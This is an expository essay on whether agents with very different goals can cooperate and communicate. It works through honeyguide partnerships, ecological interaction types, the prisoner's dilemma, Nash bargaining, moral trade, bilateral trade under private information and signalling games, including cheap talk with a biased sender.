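# Whether very different agents need shared goals or mutual understanding to interact meaningfully

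## What does it mean for very different agents to interact meaningfully?

Agents with different goals and ways of perceiving the world interact constantly. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all asked what makes this possible, and whether the two sides need a shared goal or some understanding of each other's minds. For example, honey hunters in parts of Africa shout, whistle or bang on trees to attract the greater honeyguide, a wild bird that answers with a chattering call and flies towards a bees' nest. The paper *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* describes how the hunter then subdues the bees with fire, opens the nest with tools and takes the honey, after which the bird eats the leftover wax.

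The man and the bird both benefit when the bees' nest is opened, but they share little else. The man wants honey and the bird wants wax. Neither can explain itself to the other, and the man has no obvious way to find out what the search is like for the bird. How meaningful their interaction is depends on what one means by "goal", "understanding" and "meaningful".

### Agents, goals and interests

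An agent is anything that selects actions in a way that tends to bring about some outcomes rather than others, whether or not it is conscious. People, honeyguides, trading companies and chess programs all qualify. The definition is deliberately broad, because requiring consciousness would settle much of what is in dispute in advance.

Two agents share a goal when both want the same outcome for its own sake, as when parents want their sick child to recover. Common interest is weaker, requiring only that two agents rank at least some outcomes the same way, whatever their reasons. The hunter and the honeyguide both prefer an open nest to a closed one, but each wants it open as a means to something else, so they have a common interest and, as far as anyone can tell, no shared goal. Two gulls do not share a goal just because both "want the same fish". Each wants to be the one that eats it, and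 those are different outcomes.

The literature does not always distinguish these. Bronstein and Sridhar (2024), in *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, quote two of the many definitions of cooperation in biology. The first says that individuals cooperate when they act, together or in turn, to achieve a shared goal. The second defines cooperation as behaviour that benefits a recipient and that natural selection has favoured because of that benefit, which requires no goal. Anyone who adopts the first definition has made shared goals a condition of cooperation before examining any evidence, unless "goal" includes a means to an end, such as an open nest.

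A shared goal does not remove every conflict. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod notes that a sister may count her brother's welfare among her own interests and still be at odds with him. He therefore treats self-interest as a mild assumption, since it means only that concern for others does not completely settle when to cooperate with them.

### Three kinds of understanding

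The word "understanding" covers at least three abilities. Predictive understanding is being able to forecast what the other agent will do. Interpretive understanding is knowing what it wants, believes or means. Experiential understanding is knowing what it is like to be that agent, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked about bats.

An example from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) helps distinguish predictive, interpretive and experiential understanding. A pedestrian is walking fast while looking at a phone. A self-driving car that only extrapolates the pedestrian's path has predictive understanding. If the car also detects that the pedestrian has not noticed it, it has some interpretive understanding, and its forecast should improve, because people who have seen a car tend to stop at the kerb. Experiential understanding would mean knowing what it is like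 to be that pedestrian, absorbed in a message. Experiential understanding can also exist without predictive understanding. A widow may know well what another widow's grief is like and still have no idea whether the other will come to dinner.

Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" more broadly, applying it even to behaviour that evolution or trial and error has fitted to a partner's behaviour, with no reasoning on either side. They also argue that interpretation matters. In principle, an agent that knows its partner's strategy, meaning how the partner would respond to each of the agent's possible actions, knows all it needs to keep cooperation going. In practice, nobody can observe a strategy directly, most games allow too many strategies to search through, and the partner may have reason to mislead. So agents often do well to learn the preferences and beliefs behind the behaviour. On this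 argument, interpretive understanding is valuable because it improves forecasts, and experiential understanding plays no part.

### What each side gets

Ecologists classify interactions by whether each side does better (+), worse (−) or no differently (0) than it would without the interaction. This classification ignores goals and minds. Mougi (2016), in *The roles of amensalistic and commensalistic interactions in large ecological network stability*, gives the sign pairs and several of the examples below.

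| Effect on each side | Ecologists' name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| + / + | Mutualism | An insect takes nectar and carries pollen between flowers |
| + / 0 | Commensalism | A remora attaches itself to a shark |
| + / − | Antagonism, including predation and parasitism | A predator eats its prey |
| − / 0 | Amensalism | A large animal crushes the grass it walks on |
| − / − | Competition | Two species draw on the same limited food |
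| 0 / 0 | Neutralism | Two species live side by side with no noticeable effect on each other |

Predation and competition each have their own row, but indifference is harder to place. Two agents that leave each other alone belong in the 0/0 row, yet the animal that crushes the grass is also indifferent to it and still damages it. An agent can do a great deal of harm without competing with its neighbour or wanting anything from it.

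Whether an effect is recorded as zero depends partly on the threshold the observer chooses. *MMinte*, a program that predicts interactions among microbes, counts an interaction only when a species' growth rate differs by more than 10 percent from its rate in isolation.

A pair of species can also move from one row of the table to another. Pringle (2016), in *Orienting the Interaction Compass*, arranges the types of interaction around a compass with neutralism at the centre, and discusses an experiment in which one pair moved most of the way round. Hoek and colleagues used two engineered strains of yeast. One could not make the amino acid leucine but overproduced tryptophan, and the other could not make tryptophan but overproduced leucine. By changing only the food supply, the experimenters changed how the strains interacted. When both amino acids were scarce, each strain needed the other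 to survive, and when both were plentiful, the strains competed strongly. Mougi describes a similar shift in theory. As one partner in a mutualism supplies less and less, the interaction changes from +/+ to +/0, and then to +/− once that partner overexploits the other. Whether two kinds of agent can cooperate therefore depends on their circumstances.

### Three standards of "meaningful"

The top row of the table corresponds to mutual benefit, the weakest of three possible standards for a meaningful interaction. An interaction meets this standard if both sides do better than they would without it. The yeast strains do so when food is short, although they interact only by each taking up an amino acid that the other overproduces.

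Responsive exchange also requires each side to adjust its behaviour to the other's signals. The hunter and the honeyguide meet this requirement, but the yeast, as described, do not. The hunter calls, the bird chatters and leads, and the hunter keeps signalling as he follows. In *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, 74 of the 77 hunters who worked with the birds said they used sounds to keep the bird's attention on the way.

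Recognition is the strongest standard. It requires each side to treat the other's ends as mattering for their own sake, which behaviour alone rarely establishes. Yao hunters in northern Mozambique consistently reward the honeyguide with wax, which could reflect regard for the bird, self-interest, or both. *To Bees or Not to Bees* connects the custom to a belief that an unrewarded bird will guide people to fewer nests, and to dangerous animals instead. A hunter who leaves wax for that reason is protecting his future supply of honey, though he may also care about the bird. The bird's behaviour can be explained without assuming that the hunter's ends matter to it.

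The partnership between honeyguides and people therefore meets two of the three standards for meaningful interaction, but probably not the one that requires recognition. The same would be true of most trade between strangers, since a shopkeeper and a customer can haggle to a price that suits both without caring about each other. A biologist who calls the honeyguide a partner and a moral philosopher who denies that there is any relationship may agree on every fact about the bird. They would also look for different evidence, because measuring how each side fares is enough to show mutual benefit, whereas a claim of recognition depends on motives.

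### Payoffs, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the idea of doing better or worse precise. Each agent, or player, picks a strategy, and every combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, a number representing how highly that player ranks the outcome. The number need not represent money or pleasure.

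A situation is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, as in chess or two-player poker. It is mixed-motive when interests partly agree and partly conflict. In games of pure common interest, the opposite of zero-sum games, anything that raises one player's payoff raises the other's. Dafoe and colleagues argue that complete conflict is rare. They cite a classification of the simplest games, in which two players have two strategies each and rank the four possible outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games, the players have some common interest. A third player makes total opposition impossible. If every gain for A is a loss for both B and C, then B and C win and lose together, so they have a reason to cooperate. This is a good argument that conflict need not be total, but it is weaker evidence of how often agents actually end up in conflict, because real situations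 are not spread evenly across the 144 games.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. It can be stable and bad for everyone, and the standard demonstration is the prisoner's dilemma. In the familiar story a prosecutor separately invites two prisoners to confess, and each does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both stayed silent. Axelrod sets the game out with the following payoffs, Row's first:

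| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better to defect either way, and the same holds for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

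Any payoffs produce the dilemma if the temptation to defect alone (5) is highest, followed by the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the lone cooperator's payoff (0). Axelrod also requires the reward for mutual cooperation to exceed the average of the highest and lowest payoffs, here 2.5, so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

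Agents with different tastes can still face a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) gives an example in which Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one, and each must choose whether to keep their cap or hand it over. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, a swap gives both of them 3, and no swap leaves both with 1. Whoever receives a cap without giving one has 4, and the other has nothing. Their different tastes make the swap worthwhile, but each is better off keeping their cap whatever the other does.

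The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the argument assumes little. The argument compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so it applies even where the two sides' gains have no common measure, as with honey and wax. The players need not be selfish. Two charities devoted to different causes could face the same dilemma. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so ignorance of the other side does not cause the dilemma, and in a single round better knowledge of the other's wishes would not resolve it.

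Two players who valued every outcome identically could not face a prisoner's dilemma, because the dilemma requires a lone defector to receive a higher payoff than a lone cooperator. In other games, the problem is that players don't know each other's preferences. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing what to work on. One strongly prefers a particular problem, and the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know what the colleague prefers, the two may choose different problems, leaving both worse off. Once the flexible researcher knows the preference, they can predict the colleague's choice and work on the same problem.

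### Two opposing starting points

In the eighteenth century David Hume imagined two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but neither feels any kindness for the other or expects a favour to be returned, so both work alone and lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

On one view, the farmers lack a common purpose and a reason to trust each other's word. Cooperation, on this view, depends on agents sharing a goal and understanding what the other means. Its supporters can point out that even agents with identical interests need some common ground before a signal has any meaning.

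On the opposing view, cooperation depends on incentives and feedback, so the farmers need a future in which each can respond in kind to the other's help or refusal. Axelrod argues that self-interested players can come to cooperate if they keep meeting and don't know which encounter will be the last. He explains the exchange of favours in the United States Senate this way, without assuming that senators have become more honest or public-spirited than their predecessors.

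## Can agents that want different things both gain from each other?

Bill and Rose, who each preferred the other's cap, could gain from a swap only because their tastes differed. A second example shows how large such a gain can be. Two agents, A and B, are dividing two resources, X and Y. They can split either one in any proportion, and half of a resource is worth half as much as the whole. A values all of X at 8 and all of Y at 2, while B values them at 3 and 7.

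| Division | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes half of X and half of Y | 5 | 5 |
| A takes X, B takes Y | 8 | 7 |

Both agents do better under the second division, even though neither has produced anything new. If B also valued the resources at 8 and 2, their combined total would be 10 however they divided them, so one agent could gain only if the other lost.

Whether both agents can gain from a trade depends on how each values one resource relative to the other. Starting from the even split, A benefits from any exchange that brings it more than a quarter of a unit of X for each unit of Y it gives up. B benefits if it gives up less than two and a third units of X for each unit of Y it receives. Any rate between those limits benefits both. If B instead valued X at 80 and Y at 20, it would value each resource ten times as much as A does, but no trade would benefit both because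 their relative values would be the same.

Different goals are only one source of gain. Two people with identical tastes will trade if one has all the bread and the other all the water. Differences in what each can produce relatively efficiently, which economists call comparative advantage, also make exchange worthwhile.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Many other divisions are also better for both agents than the even split. For instance, B could add a tenth of Y to the swap, which would give A 8.2 and leave B with 6.3. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed a way to choose among such deals.

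The calculation starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. If A and B would fall back on the even split, the disagreement point (d1, d2) is (5, 5). When a deal is worth u1 to A and u2 to B, A gains u1 − d1 and B gains u2 − d2. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of these gains, (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).

| Deal | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
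|---|---|---|---|
| A takes X, B takes Y | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| As above, but A gives B a tenth of X | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.06 |
| As above, but B gives A a tenth of Y | 3.2 | 1.3 | 4.16 |

Larger concessions lower the product further. If A hands over a share s of X, the product is (3 − 8s)(2 + 3s), or 6 − 7s − 24s². If B hands over a share t of Y, the product is (3 + 2t)(2 − 7t), or 6 − 17t − 14t². Every other division is worse for both agents than one of these, so the full swap is Nash's solution.

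Nash derived the product from conditions, or axioms, that he thought any solution should meet:

- The agents do not settle on a deal if another would give both of them more.
- If the two agents' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice.
- The choice does not depend on the units or the zero point of either agent's scale, because both are arbitrary.

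The proof that only the product satisfies all four axioms starts by rescaling the numbers so that disagreement gives (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product gives (1, 1). No available deal can then give the agents a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1, and Nash counts lotteries as available deals. All the deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. The solution for that set is (1, 1), because it is the only deal that treats the agents equally and that they cannot both improve on. By the third axiom, it remains the solution when the extra deals are removed.

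The fourth axiom matters most for agents that have little in common. Multiplying B's values by 100 makes X worth 300 to B, Y worth 700 and the even split worth 500. B's gain from the swap is now 200 and the product is 600, but every other product has also grown a hundredfold, so the swap's is still the largest. A rule that maximised the sum of the values would choose the swap with the original numbers, but after the multiplication it would give B everything, for a total of 1,000 against 708 for the swap. Nash's solution therefore needs no common scale for comparing honey with wax.

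It does need a measure of how strongly each agent prefers some things to others, which Nash obtained from choices between gambles. A's values of 8 and 2 mean that A would be as happy with Y for certain as with a one-in-four chance of X. An agent that chose inconsistently among gambles would have no such numbers.

In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter nine small objects. In the solution, Bill receives a pen, a toy and a knife, and gives up a book, a whip, a bat and a ball. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so giving it to Jack reduces their combined gain. Bill does so because he has no money and nothing better to offer in return. With the ball included, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Without it, they would gain 14 and 4, a product of 56.

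Nash's axioms leave room for dispute over how to divide the gains. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different unique solution from a different set of four axioms. Nash's solution also depends heavily on the disagreement point. If A would keep three quarters of both resources when talks failed, the disagreement point would be (7.5, 2.5), and the solution would give A all of X and about a fifth of Y. Nash's 1950 model excludes force, because neither side can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cases where threats play a role.

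### Moral trade

In the swap of X for Y, A doesn't care what happens to Y once B has it. People with opposed moral views do care what the other side does with its resources, but Ord (2015) argues in *Moral Trade* that they can still trade, and that their moral disagreement can be what makes the trade possible.

In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun-control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. If the charities are about equally effective, the donations cancel out. An onlooker suggests that they both give the money to Oxfam instead, an anti-poverty charity they both admire. Each would rather see their own $1,000 win the fight over the bill, but the other's donation would offset it, and both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to a stalemate.

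The deal can still work if the donors disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each will see the two opposed donations as together equivalent to $500 for their own side. Each should still agree to the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaigners.

Some people have tried this. In 2000 and 2004, websites let American voters in different states exchange votes. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012, a site called Repledge set out to cancel Republican donations against Democratic ones and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, which Ord tentatively attributes to unresolved legal questions.

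Ord regards lack of trust as the main practical obstacle, and distinguishes two kinds of trust. In another of his examples, Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul becomes a vegetarian. She needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. Occasional checks can help, as can a deposit that Paul would lose if he cheated. She also needs to know that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. No contract can secure this, since even Paul may not know what he would have done.

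A person's moral theory also affects how far others can trust them. Most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, imply that Victoria should break the deal if nobody could enforce it and her reputation were safe. People who think breaking a promise is wrong regardless of the results are safer partners, even for those who reject that view.

Moral trade may also encourage the behaviour it is meant to reduce. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they came to believe the offers did more harm than good. I'm not sure that is enough, because the person who makes an offer sees the benefit of that one deal but may not see how it encourages bad behaviour among many other people.

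Threats are a more serious version of the same problem, because a group can profit by threatening to do what others find abhorrent. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that unless something prevents such threats, the future could lose much of its value, or even be worse than nothing.

### Where the gains vanish

Nash considered only situations in which both sides could gain, but in some situations they can't. The clearest case is a zero-sum division, as when A and B both value X at 8 and Y at 2. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the two can regain a common interest if one can also benefit the other at some loss to itself, provided that their underlying preferences are not perfectly opposed. For example, if A could also repair B's roof, B might let A have more of X.

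An agent that wants to thwart its partner is harder to deal with, but some spite does not rule out a bargain. If A counts every point B gains as two points lost, then with the original values it would refuse the full swap, because its gain of 3 would not make up for the 4 it loses from B's gain of 2. It would accept all of X plus a fifth of Y. A then gains 3.4 and B gains 0.6, which leaves A ahead by 2.2 after subtracting twice B's gain. Spite on one side therefore worsens the terms for the other. If both agents count a point gained by the other as a point lost, each one's net gain is the other's net loss, so no division can please both. No division can please both if A wants only B's failure, either.

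Cooperation can also fail because a prize can't be divided. Ord describes two people who could achieve more by working together on one project, but each thinks joining the other's project is slightly less worthwhile than working alone on their own. Suppose each values working alone at 5, teaming up on their own project at 10, and teaming up on the other's at 4. Neither will simply agree to join the other's project. If the choice recurs every week, they can take turns. If it arises only once, they can toss a coin, which gives each an expected value of 7, or the person whose project they choose can compensate the other. The coin toss fails if the loser can back out afterward, and compensation fails if the person offering it has nothing the other wants.

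Finally, one agent may have nothing to gain from any deal, either because it already has all it wants or because it wants only things the other cannot provide or affect. It then has no reason to bargain, even if it isn't hostile to the other. A much stronger agent that could take what it wanted by force might also have no reason to bargain.

### Is wanting a deal a shared goal?

A and B both prefer the swap to the even split, so they have a common interest. Someone who thinks that cooperation requires shared goals could reply that wanting the swap is itself a shared goal. But their common interest is much weaker than that, because each agent wants the swap only for what it gains. A would rather have both resources, worth 10 to it, than X alone, even though B would then have nothing.

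The bargain in Moral trade doesn't depend on Rebecca and Christopher both valuing Oxfam's work, although that shared value makes the reply look more plausible. Each could instead agree to give $1,000 to a second favourite cause, perhaps an animal shelter for Rebecca and an opera house for Christopher, even if neither cared about the other's choice. Both would still prefer this to paying for a stalemate.

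If "shared goal" covered any arrangement that two parties both prefer to the alternative, every voluntary exchange would involve one by definition, and the claim that cooperation requires a shared goal would no longer exclude anybody. Ord cites a distinction by John Rawls that separates such arrangements from shared goals. The parties to a "modus vivendi" agree for instrumental reasons, whereas those in an "overlapping consensus" agree "for the right reasons".

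### The price of not knowing what the other wants

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. Myerson and Satterthwaite dropped that assumption in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range and likelihood of the other's possible valuations. The ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a beneficial trade exists. Either can walk away, and no outsider subsidises them. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

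A buyer and a seller both have a reason to misstate their valuations. Suppose a bicycle is worth $40 to its owner and $60 to a buyer. Charging the buyer whatever value the seller reports can keep the buyer honest, because the buyer can't lower the price by pretending to want the bicycle less. Similarly, paying the seller whatever value the buyer reports can keep the seller honest. But then the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $60, and somebody else has to provide the missing $20. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other scheme avoids a shortfall on average. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, the necessary subsidy averages about $16.67 per pair of buyer and seller, which is as much as the pair gains from trade on average.

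Without a subsidy, some of those trades must fail. In this example, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the owner of the bicycle asks for about $51.67 and the buyer offers about $48.33, so there is no sale, although any price between $40 and $60 would have suited both. Seven of every sixteen beneficial trades fail in this way. They are the ones with the least to gain, so the traders still capture about 84 percent of the total possible benefit.

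Later work shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) found that the loss is at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people regardless of their wealth, and found that fully efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

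Having more than one thing to trade can also help. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) studied two agents and two assets. If each agent owns one asset, efficient trade is impossible when the assets are substitutes but possible when they are worth more together than separately, because each agent will then pay more for the missing asset than the other would accept for it.

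The agents do not always need to know each other's exact valuations. If everyone knows that the bicycle is worth less than $50 to any seller and more than $50 to any buyer, a fixed price of $50 always lets both gain. It can also be enough for one side to know the other's valuation. If the buyer knows that the bicycle is worth $40 to the seller, the buyer can offer just over $40 whenever they value it at more than that. This is a narrow kind of interpretive understanding, and the buyer does not need to know what owning a bicycle is like for the seller.

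The theorem still applies if the buyer and seller first ask each other what the bicycle is worth to them, because it covers every bargaining procedure. The buyer still gains by sounding less keen, and the seller by sounding more attached to the bicycle. Whether either should believe such cheap talk, meaning signals that require no sacrifice and bind nobody, depends on how far their interests overlap.

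## How much must interests overlap for signals to be believed?

If every bicycle buyer wants to seem barely interested, the seller learns nothing when a buyer claims to have little interest. Talk is informative only when the speaker would want the listener to believe different things in different circumstances. In the simplest case, the two agents' interests overlap completely.

### Lewis's signalling game

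In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how signals could acquire meaning by convention. Planer and Godfrey-Smith retell one of his examples, from the American Revolution, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea, but he can't organise the defence. Paul Revere can, but he sees only the lanterns in the church tower. There are two states (land and sea), two signals (one lantern and two) and two acts (prepare for land and prepare for sea). Both men get a payoff of 1 if Revere's act fits the state, and 0 otherwise.

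The sexton has four strategies: one lantern for land and two for sea, the reverse, always one, or always two. Revere also has four. Of the 16 combinations, only two always succeed, the code "one if by land, two if by sea" and its reverse. Lewis called such a combination a signalling system. Both work equally well, so the meaning of one lantern is purely conventional.

The game also has equilibria in which nobody communicates. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, Revere gains nothing by watching the tower, and if Revere ignores the tower, the sexton gains nothing by changing his lanterns. So a signal can be meaningless even when both men want exactly the same outcome.

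Lewis's agents were rational, and each knew much about what the other wanted and believed. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that much simpler agents can reach a signalling system. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes the learning process with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act on it. Both put their balls back, and if the act fits the state, each adds another ball like the one it drew to the same urn.

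Suppose the sexton and Revere learned this way over many nights, with land and sea equally likely. At first they succeed half the time. One night the army comes by land, the sexton draws "one lantern" and Revere draws "prepare for land". The sexton's land urn now holds two one-lantern balls and one two-lantern ball, and Revere's one-lantern urn holds two land balls and one sea ball. The next time the army comes by land, they succeed with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61 percent. If it comes by sea, their chance of success drops to about 42 percent, because Revere is now more likely to take one lantern to mean land. Averaged over both routes, their chance of success has risen from 50 percent to 51.4 percent.

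Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that, with two equally likely states, these small gains lead the urn learners to perfect coordination in the long run with probability 1. The learners settle on one of two codes by chance. Neither needs a prior agreement or any idea of what the other is thinking. Hu and colleagues point out that the players may not even know they are in a communication game.

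The guarantee does not extend far beyond this case. Hu and colleagues proved that in larger games the chance of success still tends to rise, but the learners can settle permanently on a flawed code. With three states and three signals, for instance, one signal may end up covering two states while the other two signals both stand for the third. The pair then succeeds only two thirds of the time. Martínez reports in *Deception as Cooperation* that, in a related evolutionary model of the three-state game, just under 5 percent of simulations failed to reach a perfect code.

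*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes a different problem, which arises in evolving populations when one state of the world is much more likely than the others. If the army came by sea nine times out of ten, a receiver who always prepared for the sea would be right 90 percent of the time without looking at the tower. Once receivers stop looking, senders have no reason to be informative, and the population can get stuck ignoring signals. A little random mutation sometimes gets it out of this pattern.

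### When the sender exaggerates

The sexton had no reason to mislead Revere. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes cases where an informed sender and an uninformed receiver want somewhat different responses. Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge and reports to a town council, which decides how much to spend on repairs. The amount needed, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in millions of dollars. If the council spends y, its loss is (y − x)², so it wants to spend exactly what is needed. The engineer's loss is (y − x − b)², so the engineer wants the council to spend b more than that. Both know b. Reports cost nothing, and nobody can punish the engineer for a false one.

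The council can't rely on exact figures. If it believed them, the engineer would add b to each one. If it subtracted b to compensate, the engineer would add 2b.

Vaguer reports can be credible. Suppose the engineer says only which of several ranges x falls in, and the council spends the midpoint of that range. Call the boundaries of the ranges a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N = 1. When x lies exactly on a boundary, the engineer must be indifferent between reporting the range below and the range above. The engineer's ideal spending, a_i + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

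a_i + b = ½ [(a_{i−1} + a_i)/2 + (a_i + a_{i+1})/2]

This simplifies to

a_{i+1} − a_i = (a_i − a_{i−1}) + 4b

so each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. The lengths of all N ranges add up to 1, which gives N·a₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. The first range must have some length, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

For a bias of $50,000, or b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the engineer can send at most three distinguishable messages. The cut-offs are at 2/15 and 7/15, or about $133,000 and $467,000, and the council responds to the three messages by spending about $67,000, $300,000 and $733,000. High figures are the least precise because an exaggerating engineer would most like to use them.

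| Engineer's bias | Most messages possible | Reduction in the council's expected loss, compared with no report |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 22 | 99.6% |
| $10,000 | 7 | 96% |
| $50,000 | 3 | 81% |
| $100,000 | 2 | 63% |
| $250,000 or more | 1 | 0% |

The engineer and the council want different amounts spent whatever the state of the bridge, so they don't share a goal even when the bias is $1,000. They can still communicate well, and the engineer's expected loss falls by exactly as much as the council's. The engineer would be better off if the council could trust precise figures, but it can't, because trusting them would give the engineer a reason to inflate them.

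In the last row of the table, the bias is $250,000. If the bridge needs $200,000 of work, the engineer and the council would still both rather spend $300,000 than $900,000. They have a good deal of common interest but can't use it, because a single message that covers every case gives the council no information. Some overlap is therefore not always enough. A small bias doesn't ensure communication either, because the council may ignore the engineer's reports, as Revere could ignore the tower.

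### Measuring common interest

Few conflicts consist of one side always wanting a little more of the same thing. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) looked for a more general relationship between common interest and communication by sampling games with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. Sender and receiver each rank the acts in every state. The measure of common interest, C, amounts to the share of pairs of acts that both rank in the same order. Each state has three pairs, so there are nine comparisons and C can take ten values, from 0 if the rankings are reversed in every state to 1 if they are identical in every state.

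They generated 1,500 games for each value of C, choosing every payoff at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99. A computer then searched each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts vary with the state, which can happen only if the sender sends information and the receiver uses it. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose at every step from a small minority at C = 0 to its highest value at C = 1. Even at C = 1 the share was below 100 percent, because in about a ninth of those games the same act is best in every state and the receiver has nothing to learn.

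The search method can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher. Random payoffs are also a poor guide to how often real agents can communicate, because real situations may not resemble them. The steady rise in the shares is more informative than the share at any particular level.

A few games had an informative equilibrium even at C = 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example, shown here with the sender's payoff first:

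| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| **Act 2** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| **Act 3** | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In every state, the sender's favourite act is the receiver's least favourite. Yet the following strategies are in equilibrium. The sender sends red in state 1 and blue in state 3, and tosses a coin to choose between them in state 2. The receiver responds to red with act 1, and to blue with act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

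When the receiver sees red, there is a two-in-three chance that the state is 1, where act 3 gives the receiver a payoff of 6, and a one-in-three chance that it is 2, where act 3 gives nothing. Act 3 is therefore worth 4 on average, while act 1 is worth about 4.7, so the receiver chooses act 1, which also suits the sender. When the receiver sees blue, each of the three acts is worth 2 on average to both the receiver and the sender. By not distinguishing some states from others, the sender gives the receiver a choice on which their interests no longer conflict.

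In this example, information passes between the agents, but neither benefits. Without signals, the receiver would always choose act 1, which gives the sender 3 on average and the receiver about 3.3. They get the same average payoffs in the informative equilibrium, so the exchange fails even the weakest standard of meaningful interaction. The equilibrium is also fragile, since the receiver could ignore the signals without lowering its payoff. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found that some other games at C = 0 have less fragile equilibria.

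The example also depends on how C measures conflict. C counts only the order of preferences, and in state 1 both sides rate act 1 almost as highly as their favourite. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez devised a stricter measure that takes account of this, and still found games that had an informative equilibrium despite having no common interest. Planer and Godfrey-Smith write that informative equilibria appear to be impossible in zero-sum games, though they know of no proof. In such games, signals at least can't help the receiver in equilibrium, because the receiver's gain would be the sender's loss, and the sender could avoid it by sending the same signal every time.

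### Exploitation in turns

An equilibrium may exist without agents ever reaching it. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) therefore simulated populations of senders and receivers in which strategies that earned more than average became more common. The simulations covered 1,500 random games at each value of C, each started from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, for 15 million runs in all. The proportion of runs in which communication evolved had a correlation of 0.999 with the earlier results.

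At C = 0, communication persisted in about ten thousand runs, no more than 2 percent of the total at that level. Most of these runs cycled, some appeared chaotic, and none settled into an informative equilibrium. In a simplified cycle, the sender begins with a perfectly informative code, and the receiver uses it to choose the acts that are worst for the sender. The sender then switches the signals so that the receiver's responses produce the sender's favourite acts. The receiver adapts, the sender switches again, and the signals remain informative throughout because each side exploits the other in turn. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added mutation to the model, communication at C = 0 disappeared, so it would be unwise to rely on these cycles.

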